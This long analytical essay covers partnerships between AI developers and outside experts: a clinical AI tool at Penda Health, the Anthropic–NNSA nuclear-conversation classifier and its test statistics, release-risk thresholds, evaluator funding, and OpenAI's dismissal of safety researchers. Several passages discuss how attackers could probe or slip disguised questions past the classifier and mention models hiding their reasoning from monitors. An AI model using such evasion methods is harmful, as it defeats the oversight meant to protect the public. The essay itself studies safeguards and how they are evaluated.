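Support at rollout also seems important. During the first month, when clinicians had received training but little encouragement, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. In March Penda added coaching, praised clinicians who used the tool well, and told each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved. Treatment errors were then 13% lower with the tool. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians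 using the tool, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently.

Korom and colleagues see this as evidence for active support. It may be, but engineers also made the tool faster during the first month, and clinicians had time to get used to it. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, and errors in choosing tests fell slightly less in the later period (10%) than in the earlier one (14%).

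A future trial could separate some of these causes by using the same model in four groups of clinics. Two groups would get warnings that local clinicians had helped design, and two would get the vendor's standard warnings. Within each pair, one group would also get coaching. If coaching made both designs work equally well, clinics might do better to spend money on coaches than on more design workshops. Before risking any patient's care, researchers could run both designs silently on the same visits and ask physicians which caught more real errors.

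### Better-run organisations

Selection bias is another problem with comparisons between organisations. A hospital that asks nurses to help design a tool may also have better managers, more staff and more reliable records, so its patients might do better whatever tool it used.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 hospitals are well run and make 2 serious errors per 1,000 patients, while the other 50 are badly run and make 6. Suppose that 40 of the well-run hospitals involve clinicians early, but only 10 of the badly run ones do, and that this involvement has no effect on errors. The hospitals that involve clinicians will still average 2.8 errors per 1,000 patients, and the others 5.2. Someone who compared the two averages might conclude that early involvement cuts errors almost by half.

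Penda is an unusual chain of clinics. It had electronic records from 2017, regular audits and a quality team. Earlier automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised its adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A company like this may be better than most at designing a tool with clinicians and getting them to use it. But Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left less room for the tool to help, so a weaker clinic might gain more.

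Random assignment within Penda avoids this problem when researchers test whether the tool works there, because both groups have the same employer. It can't show whether joint design works, because Penda had only one design process. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign design processes to enough teams that one brilliant engineer or bad manager couldn't determine the result.

### The failures that experts catch

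The case for involving experts is strongest for failures that happen in users' daily work. Clinicians and nurses can point out a warning that comes too late or a request for a test the clinic doesn't offer, and such problems can affect safety. During the first month at Penda, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The warnings didn't appear reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda concluded that correct use of the tool might have prevented the death.

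There is less evidence that early involvement prevents errors in the medical advice itself. In one case at Penda, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that was unsuitable in early pregnancy, even though its instructions included guidance from Penda's experts. A few specialists in a workshop are unlikely to think of every such case. For these errors, it is probably more useful to have a large, varied set of test questions and physicians who keep adding the mistakes that clinics report.

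The cases also support keeping experts involved more than they support involving them early. The university consultants who advised on the teaching chatbot had input at the start but did little of the later rating. At Penda, clinicians and the quality team kept changing AI Consult after clinics began using it. Early consultation would probably not have revealed that the tool was too slow, because the delay grew as more clinicians used it at the same time.

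## Can partners build a safeguard together without sharing their secrets?

Penda's clinicians could keep improving AI Consult because they saw the notes, the warnings and often what happened next. Nuclear weapons specialists can't work as openly with an AI developer, because their knowledge is classified and its users' conversations are private. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, still built a classifier for nuclear conversations together, with help from the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

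So partners can build a safeguard without sharing their secrets. It is much harder for them to find out how well it works.

### From red teaming to a working classifier

Anthropic has described the work in enough detail to reconstruct the steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They started in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, and Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings.
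2. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time, rather like a spam filter.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts, some concerning and some benign, based on examples from the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
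5. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels.
6. Anthropic revised the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments, and the partners repeated the cycle.
7. Anthropic switched the classifier on for part of Claude's traffic.

Anthropic and the NNSA designed the classifier together, at least up to the sixth step. The NNSA's list determined what the classifier looks for, and the agency's comments led to changes before the classifier processed any user conversations. In its account, Anthropic mentions no role for the agency in deciding how much traffic to monitor or what to do about a user whose conversation looks concerning.

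The partners may also have had to clarify what they meant by "safeguard." To an AI developer, a safeguard is anything that prevents misuse of a model. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) explains that in nuclear law, safeguards are the technical and legal measures that stop countries from diverting civil nuclear material to weapons.

### What synthetic prompts kept secret

Anthropic had real conversations to test with, and the NNSA knew exactly which details matter to a weapons designer, but neither could share what it had. Synthetic prompts are invented messages that resemble what a user might write, so the NNSA could read all of them without seeing anyone's private conversation. Anthropic could write hundreds of these prompts from a few examples that the NNSA was free to share.

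Suppose the NNSA knows that two harmless-looking topics, taken together, interest hardly anyone except weapons designers, but the reason is classified. It could list the combination as an indicator without giving the reason, and Anthropic could then write fifty questions that combine the topics and fifty that each cover only one.

The list still reveals what the experts find alarming. Someone who could send the classifier unlimited questions might work out some of the list from the answers. The NNSA could make the indicators vaguer to prevent this, but vague indicators would probably flag more students and journalists. The secrecy rules therefore limit how precise the classifier can be.

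Guerra and Khlaaf worry about a more direct leak. They criticise plans to have language models write licensing documents for nuclear plants, because this would give the models access to sensitive nuclear data. Attackers could then try to extract details of plant designs or uranium enrichment. The NNSA's approach avoids most of this danger because Anthropic received indicators and example prompts, not the knowledge behind them.

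Synthetic prompts have a different weakness as a test because the same partners produced the list, the classifier and the prompts. If the NNSA left a route to a weapon off its list, the test prompts probably left it out too. The agency also had to judge a tool it had helped to design, which accountants would call a self-review threat. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If it used any of the same prompts for both, or revised the classifier until it did well on them, the published results are too favourable. Specialists from another laboratory could write new prompts for Anthropic to run once, after the last revision.

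### Reading the test results

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test. Since every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, the misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones. The concerning prompts were therefore 3.8/5.2 of the total, or about 73%. If there were 300 prompts, the results looked roughly like this:

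| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The 5.2% is the share of concerning prompts that the classifier failed to flag. Axios first reported it as the share of benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected the story. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2.5% and 9%, even for prompts just like these.

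The absence of false positives is the more surprising result, but 81 benign prompts are too few to prove much. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them (0.963^81 ≈ 0.05), so the test rules out only false positive rates above about that level, at the usual 95% confidence. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. That goes further than the test supports, particularly as real users write stranger things than people inventing examples.

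### When almost every conversation is harmless

The test is consistent with a false positive rate of 1%. As with the sepsis alerts, whether that is low enough depends on how rare the real cases are, and Anthropic has not published that figure. If, for example, 1 in 10,000 conversations were concerning, a million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 105 for every true detection.

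| Assumed false positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | False alarms per true detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 390 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 |

Overall accuracy hides this problem, just as raw agreement can hide a grader's mistakes. With a 1% false positive rate, about 99% of the labels would be correct, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

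The illustration may be too pessimistic, because it applies the same false positive rate to every conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags a question about reactors is unlikely to flag a cake recipe. If only nuclear conversations can trigger it, and 1 in 100 of those is concerning, a 1% false positive rate produces about one false alarm for each correct detection.

To show with synthetic prompts that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need about 30,000 benign prompts without a single mistake, and someone would have to check that all of them were benign. Real traffic offers an easier way. Nearly all conversations are harmless, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than the share of conversations that the classifier flags. Anthropic could publish that share without revealing anything a user wrote, but its account states only that the classifier performed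 well on real traffic.

#### The news from the Middle East

Anthropic did describe one kind of false alarm. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The test prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly benign, and these conversations fell somewhere in between.

A second review step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, cleared them by examining several flagged conversations together. One question about a country's nuclear weapons may look suspicious by itself, but much less so alongside a dozen others about the same day's news.

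A second step like this can make a poor false positive rate tolerable. In the illustration with 10,000 false alarms, suppose it clears 99% of them and keeps 95% of the true detections. Reviewers would then have about 100 false alarms and 90 real cases, instead of 10,000 and 95. These rates are also invented, and Anthropic gives none for its own second step. Reading conversations together could also help an attacker who asks about weapons in a week when many other people are asking too.

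The harm from a false alarm depends on what the classifier does next. If it only alerts a reviewer, the false alarm takes up time and exposes a harmless conversation to another person. If it blocks the answer, a nuclear engineering student, for example, can't finish an assignment. A developer can therefore accept many more false alarms from a classifier that alerts reviewers than from one that blocks answers.

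### Who would notice a missed conversation?

A false alarm leaves a record that somebody can check, but if the classifier misses a conversation, a second step that reads only flagged conversations will miss it too.

Secrecy makes it harder to find the dangerous conversations that the classifier misses. The NNSA's specialists could recognise them, but they can't read Claude's users' conversations. Anthropic has the conversations, but its staff may not know enough to recognise the danger. The partners avoided this problem when they built the classifier by using synthetic prompts, but those can't show which real conversations it has missed.

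Anthropic's best evidence on this point was accidental. Some of its red teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts in a routine exercise, and the classifier flagged them. This was a better test than the synthetic prompts in one respect, because the red teamers weren't trying to test the classifier. But they did mean their prompts to look concerning, and Anthropic doesn't say how many they sent or whether any of the prompts disguised their purpose, as a spy's presumably would.

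Disguised questions are a serious problem for any such tool. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that attackers can always find inputs that get past a language model's guardrails. They are writing about the use of these models in nuclear plants, but the objection also applies to Anthropic's classifier. The classifier still makes an attack harder, because a disguised question has to get past it and also draw a useful answer from the model. It probably works best against people who don't know what it looks for, which is another reason to keep the list secret.

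Partial deployment also leaves some conversations unchecked. Anthropic was monitoring "a percentage of Claude traffic" and didn't say how large. If it were a random 10%, a classifier that recognised 94.8% of the concerning conversations it checked would catch only about 9.5% of all concerning conversations. Someone who had ten such conversations would have a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, assuming the chances were equal and independent. A trial on part of the traffic is a sensible way to find faults like the Middle East alarms, but until Anthropic extends it, the 94.8% is a poor measure of how much protection the public has.

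The partners could learn more about misses if they ran the classifier alongside Claude in the top secret environment. NNSA staff could try questions that draw on their classified knowledge and tell Anthropic only how many the classifier missed. Anthropic would learn whether the classifier had gaps, though not always where they were. NNSA would then have to decide whether it could write a new indicator without revealing too much. Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test.

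Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The work began as consultation, and both bodies later received access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of a model's development. Their staff have experience in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. An expert with such access can use secret knowledge to choose an attack without explaining the choice to the developer. The developer will still see the attack itself, unless the test runs somewhere the developer can't observe.

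### Nuclear secrets and biological ones

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, faced the same secrecy when it held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. The experts warned that progress on weapons is difficult without highly classified information, so the workshops dealt with an earlier stage, the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civil nuclear sites. This helped only partly. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) acknowledges that much of the critical information about how sites protect themselves is also sensitive or classified, and that without it developers struggle to design tests or decide what level of risk is too high.

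The Forum suggests that knowledge that is harmful in itself is easier to identify in biology and chemistry. For a nuclear site, ordinary facts such as its layout, suppliers and staff names may become dangerous when someone combines them. A list of indicators for weapons development would probably not catch a person who asked about these facts one at a time.

A biologist without access to classified material can tell a developer in private why a question is dangerous, and the two can agree on what to keep from the public. Anthropic's arrangement with SecureBio restricts publication in this way. An NNSA specialist may not be allowed to explain the danger even in private. A joint biological safeguard could therefore rely less on vague indicators than a nuclear one, unless the biologists also drew on classified research into biological weapons. The developer has to protect its users' conversations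 in both fields, so synthetic prompts would be useful in either.

The experts at the workshops also cast some doubt on how much a nuclear classifier can achieve. They thought getting nuclear material was a bigger obstacle for an attacker than getting knowledge, and the Forum concludes that it may be better to focus on protecting the sites and the material. Guerra and Khlaaf worry more about knowledge, because poorly controlled information might help a state or group that lacks the know-how to build a weapon. Both can be right, depending on the attacker. A terrorist group without uranium gains little from even good chatbot answers, while a government with a civil nuclear programme may already have the material and lack only the expertise. The classifier matters more in the second case, although a government is also better placed to use a model that no American company monitors.

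### Will other developers use it?

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Forum, hoping it would become a "blueprint" for any developer willing to work with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

Five months later, the Forum's update on nuclear security listed classifiers as one of several possible measures and linked to Anthropic's work, but named no other developer that had built one. Some may have done so without announcing it, since announcing a classifier alerts attackers to expect it. The update also described substantial uncertainty about which measures are needed and whether the AI or nuclear industry should provide them, so the Forum had not settled on Anthropic's method as a standard.

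The method is easier to copy than the classifier. Another developer can generate synthetic prompts, but it needs a list of indicators, and the risk of a leak grows as more companies hold the list. For a similar reason, the Frontier Model Forum promises in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* to publish material on nuclear threats only after careful review by domain experts. The NNSA could avoid handing out the list by running a checking service. Each developer would build its own classifier and submit its results on a common set of prompts. The specialists would spend a good deal of time on this and would see the same few hundred prompts repeatedly.

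### After the government's break with Anthropic

A partnership with a government can also end for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. In late 2024, Axios asked whether such testing would survive the change from President Biden to President Trump. It survived, and the classifier appeared seven months into Trump's term. Anthropic later announced a multi-year partnership with the Department of Energy, in which it planned to give the department's researchers access to Claude and to a team of engineers. By then, Anthropic was listing the classifier among its past projects.

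The trouble came from another department, the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its rules against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026, the administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). On 4 March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

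The NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, so the Pentagon's designation did not decide whether the NNSA could keep working with Anthropic. But the President's order covered every agency, and agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. It is unclear how the review ended, or whether NNSA staff still test Claude.

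The dispute affected other security work. In June, parts of the National Security Agency, a separate intelligence agency, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). In September, a senior Pentagon official wrote that the designation still stood, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

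Anthropic holds both the classifier and the conversations, so it can keep the classifier running without the NNSA, but it needs the agency to keep the list of indicators up to date. Newer models can answer harder questions than the Claude 3 and 3.5 models that NNSA staff attacked in 2024, and some of those questions may match no indicator on the list. Anthropic's staff can correct false alarms about the news themselves, but they can't add an indicator based on knowledge they aren't allowed to have. The classifier would depend less on Anthropic's relations with the government if the partners had agreed in advance that another cleared body, such as a national laboratory, would take over the list if they stopped working together. An order covering all federal agencies might well have stopped the laboratories too, though, since the Department of Energy owns them.

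## Who decides when goals diverge?

A developer and its outside experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release a system. For example, NNSA specialists might accept that Anthropic's classifier misses about one concerning conversation in twenty. They could still argue with Anthropic over whether that is good enough for a more capable model, because the answer depends partly on who gains from an early release and who is harmed if something goes wrong.

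### Same evidence, different decisions

In this example with invented numbers, a developer has finished a medical chatbot. Releasing it now instead of after another round of tests and repairs is worth $10 million to the developer. A serious failure would cost $1 billion in total, but the developer would bear only 30% of that through compensation and lost customers. Patients, hospitals and insurers would bear the rest. Assume the extra round would prevent the failure.

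An outside doctor who counts the whole cost compares the 10 with 1,000 times the chance of failure. The two are equal at 1%, so she wants to wait if the chance is any higher. The developer compares the 10 with only 300 times the chance, and waits only above 3.3%. In general, someone who bears a share s of the cost C, and weighs it against a gain B from releasing now, should wait when the chance of failure p satisfies

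p > B / (s × C)

| Chance of failure | Expected total cost | Developer's expected share | Doctor's choice | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 1.5 | Release | Release |
| 2% | 20 | 6 | Wait | Release |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | Wait | Wait |

If the chance is 2%, another test that confirms the figure won't end the argument.

The developer can be more cautious than the doctor, because patients also benefit from getting a useful chatbot sooner. If an earlier release were worth a further 30 to patients, a doctor who counted everyone's gains would compare a total gain of 40 with the expected harm and wait only if the risk were above 4%. At 3.5%, she would want to release the chatbot and the developer would not.

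Waiting is also justified only if it reduces the risk enough to outweigh the delay. With the original numbers, suppose more testing would only lower the chance of failure from 2% to 1.5%. Waiting would then reduce the expected harm from failure by 5 but lose 10 through delay, so even the doctor should release. Partners who seem to disagree about the danger may instead disagree about how much another month of work would reduce it.

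### Narrowing the gap

Greater liability would bring the developer closer to the doctor's view. If the law made the developer bear 80% of the damage, its threshold would fall from 3.3% to 1.25%. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. A company with assets of 300 can't lose more than 300, however much liability the law imposes, unless the law also requires it to buy insurance.

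California is testing how far existing law reaches. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. No court has ruled on the allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. A judgment for the state would come long after the attack, but it could change the consequences other developers expect from a failure.

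Liability may also make joint work harder, because an evaluator's frank report could become evidence against the company that gave the evaluator access. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore want fewer findings in writing. In his complaint, Bonta already accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

The partners could also agree on a risk threshold, say 2%, before anyone sees the results. Their interests would still differ, but neither would know yet whether the threshold would delay this chatbot. The doctor would have to accept the release of a chatbot with a 1.5% risk, and the developer would have to delay one with a 3% risk. They would also have to agree on how to measure the risk and who can change the threshold, because it would barely constrain a developer that could raise it alone a week before launch.

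A third party could decide instead. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which outside experts would evaluate whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to the commentary, the law would create a market for independent verification that would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. The outside experts could reject a threshold that was too lax. But approving a framework is different from approving a release, and a developer could still apply a good framework badly.

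Inside a company, an executive may have to settle these arguments. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, often had to decide disputes between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune (2024). An executive knows the product and can decide quickly, but works for the side that earns the money. The arrangement also depends on one person staying, and Murati left in 2024.

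### Deadlines

Once the developer has announced a launch date, a delay may disappoint customers and give a rival time to get ahead. If this doubles the developer's loss from waiting, from 10 to 20, its threshold also doubles, to 6.7%, although the chatbot is no safer.

Deadlines also limit what evaluators can find out. Suppose they can simulate a complete deployment, and each simulation is as likely to fail as the real release. After about 90 simulations without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 3.3%, which is enough for the developer. The doctor wants the same confidence that it is below 1%, which would take about 300 simulations without a failure. If time runs out after 90, the developer can truthfully announce that the tests found no failures, even though there were too few tests to meet the doctor's standard.

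Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't show that Anthropic cut the time to meet a launch date. Some of the evidence of commercial pressure at OpenAI comes from people who left. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who moved to Anthropic in 2024, said that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. These departures suggest serious disagreement about priorities, but they don't show which tests suffered.

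One countermeasure is to do some of the work when no launch is near. During the six-week review described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce could find gaps in OpenAI's tests early enough for OpenAI to fix them before relying on the tests for its next model. The finished model would still need its own review, and OpenAI could release a model before Transluce has finished assessing the tests.

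### Money

Evaluators who depend on a developer's money have a reason to please the developer, and the evaluation fee may be only a small part of that money. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

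Suppose an evaluator earns 2 from an evaluation and 50 from other business with the same developer. A contract could guarantee the 2 whatever the evaluator finds, but an unwelcome report might still put the 50 at risk. If Accenture's report is favourable, readers won't be able to tell whether its other business with the developer influenced it. Accenture won't necessarily be lenient, and a large firm can survive losing a client more easily than a small one. Tom's Guide also describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

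That rule would exclude many consulting firms and leave more of the work to specialists, who have their own financial problems. A funding proposal on Tech Policy Press calls the current funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable". Many of these assessors are small organisations, which can easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer in other ways. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. An unpaid evaluator also needs the company's permission to evaluate its next model.

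Someone still has to pay the evaluator's staff. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, so donors may end up paying to check one of the richest companies in the industry. The central fund that Raji and colleagues propose for auditors would be fairer, but it would have to exclude firms with large contracts elsewhere in the industry, because they would still have a conflict of interest.

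### Control of information

Evaluators inside a company need employees to explain what the records mean. If employees think they could lose their jobs over these conversations, the evaluators will learn less, even if their contract entitles them to broad access.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it dismissed all three for mishandling sensitive information.

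#### Before the dismissals

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

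METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about a separate matter. Both wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

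On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article.

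#### Two accounts

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

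Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. When she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers had described. In their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the leaders denied that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated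 policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company had not approved the use of Signal, but said this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details of a leak inquiry private, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what an employee disclosed. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled, and the three say they never received a written explanation.

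The two sides also disagree about whether employees had clear rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Clear written rules would have helped under either account, because Korbak could have shown that he followed them or OpenAI could have named the one he broke.

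#### After the dismissals

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral source, but the fear is plausible whichever account is true, because an employee who doesn't know why a colleague lost his job can't tell which conversations are safe.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November programme. Their letter had asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

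The November terms make the restrictions on evaluators easier to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If employees refuse to talk, Apollo may therefore be able to tell readers how this affected its work, but that right won't protect an employee who does talk.

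Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The Knight First Amendment Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to give outside researchers legal and technical protection for good-faith research on their models. An employee who answers an approved evaluator's questions needs similar protection, with limits on what the employee may disclose.

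### Unclear responsibility

A review can also fail because nobody has to act on it. Suppose a hospital doctor records that a chatbot gives poor advice about infants. The hospital assumes the developer will fix the fault, while the engineers assume the hospital will switch the feature off. The product manager sees only that the doctor has completed the review, and the chatbot goes live with the recorded fault.

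Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a human reviewer appears to be in control but can't exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, evidence, authority or an incentive to object. Responsibility is even harder to assign when different companies supply the model, provide the interface and run the daily operations. The paper is a perspective piece and documents no case of its own, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

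Wang's account of the email is a small example. She says she had reported that she still had access, but the access remained for nearly a year. If she is right, OpenAI had a record of the problem long before she opened the sensitive message.

Reorganisations can make it unclear who is responsible. OpenAI created its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks. It reassigned the team's head in July 2024, and his successor stepped down in 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI then spread the team's work across several other teams and put governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. A spokesperson said this would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

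A committee with a named chair may work better than a team whose leader keeps leaving. An outside expert who had reported a problem to the old team would have had to find out who was now responsible for it, though there is no evidence that OpenAI lost track of a warning in this case.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming one person responsible for the safety of the whole system in use. They also want a minimum time for important reviews, and failure thresholds that stop or reverse a release. Developers should also test the reviewers by planting known errors. If a reviewer approves 500 answers in a row, the answers may all be good, or the reviewer may be approving everything. Someone could add 20 faulty answers to find out. If the reviewer catches only five, the 500 approvals are weak evidence that the answers are good. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 needs the authority to stop the system.

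### Terms for a contract

Partners can agree on most of these protections before the work starts, when the expert can still turn the job down and the developer has not yet announced a launch. The numbers below are examples.

| Term | What the contract could say | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | A named executive must hold the system back unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a serious failure is below 2% | The tests leave out an important kind of failure |
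| Review time | Evaluators get 20 business days, starting when they have the model, the documents and working accounts | The developer changes the model on day 19 |
| Funding | The developer pays a fixed fee whatever the findings, and both sides disclose their other business | The evaluator hopes for a larger contract later |
| Protected contact | Employees may discuss agreed subjects with named evaluators, and the developer must give written reasons before punishing anyone for it | An employee reveals trade secrets that the evaluators don't need |
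| Exit | Either side may leave, and both may announce that the work has ended | The evaluator can't explain why without revealing confidential information |

The wording of the stopping rule determines who benefits from a short review. If the rule used only the observed failure rate, the developer could release the chatbot after 90 simulations without a failure. Under the rule in the table, 90 would not be enough, because the chance of failure could still be as high as 3.3%. The developer would need about 150, so it would have a reason to give evaluators more time.

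The review period needs a similar rule for late changes. A small correction might add two days for repeat tests, while a newly trained model would restart the 20 days. Otherwise, evaluators could spend most of their time on a version that the developer never releases.

Protected contact requires a compromise over records. OpenAI objected to Signal. A written record would let a company investigate a suspected leak, and it could protect an employee by showing exactly what he said. But employees may say less if their managers can read every conversation. An outside lawyer could keep the records and open them only if one side made a specific complaint. The lawyer, or someone else outside the employee's management, could also check the written reasons for any punishment.

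Exit terms should give evaluators an option short of resigning. In METR's pilot of early 2026, a company could leave without the public finding out. A better contract might let evaluators suspend their work and publish a short notice that they lack the access they need, without revealing confidential details. The developer could then restore access before the evaluators left for good.

Someone also has to enforce these terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes dispute resolution among its protocols. A small non-profit can hardly afford a long lawsuit against OpenAI, and a court might not rule until months after the model's release. The contract could instead name an independent arbitrator who must decide within a few days, and bar the developer from releasing the model until that decision.
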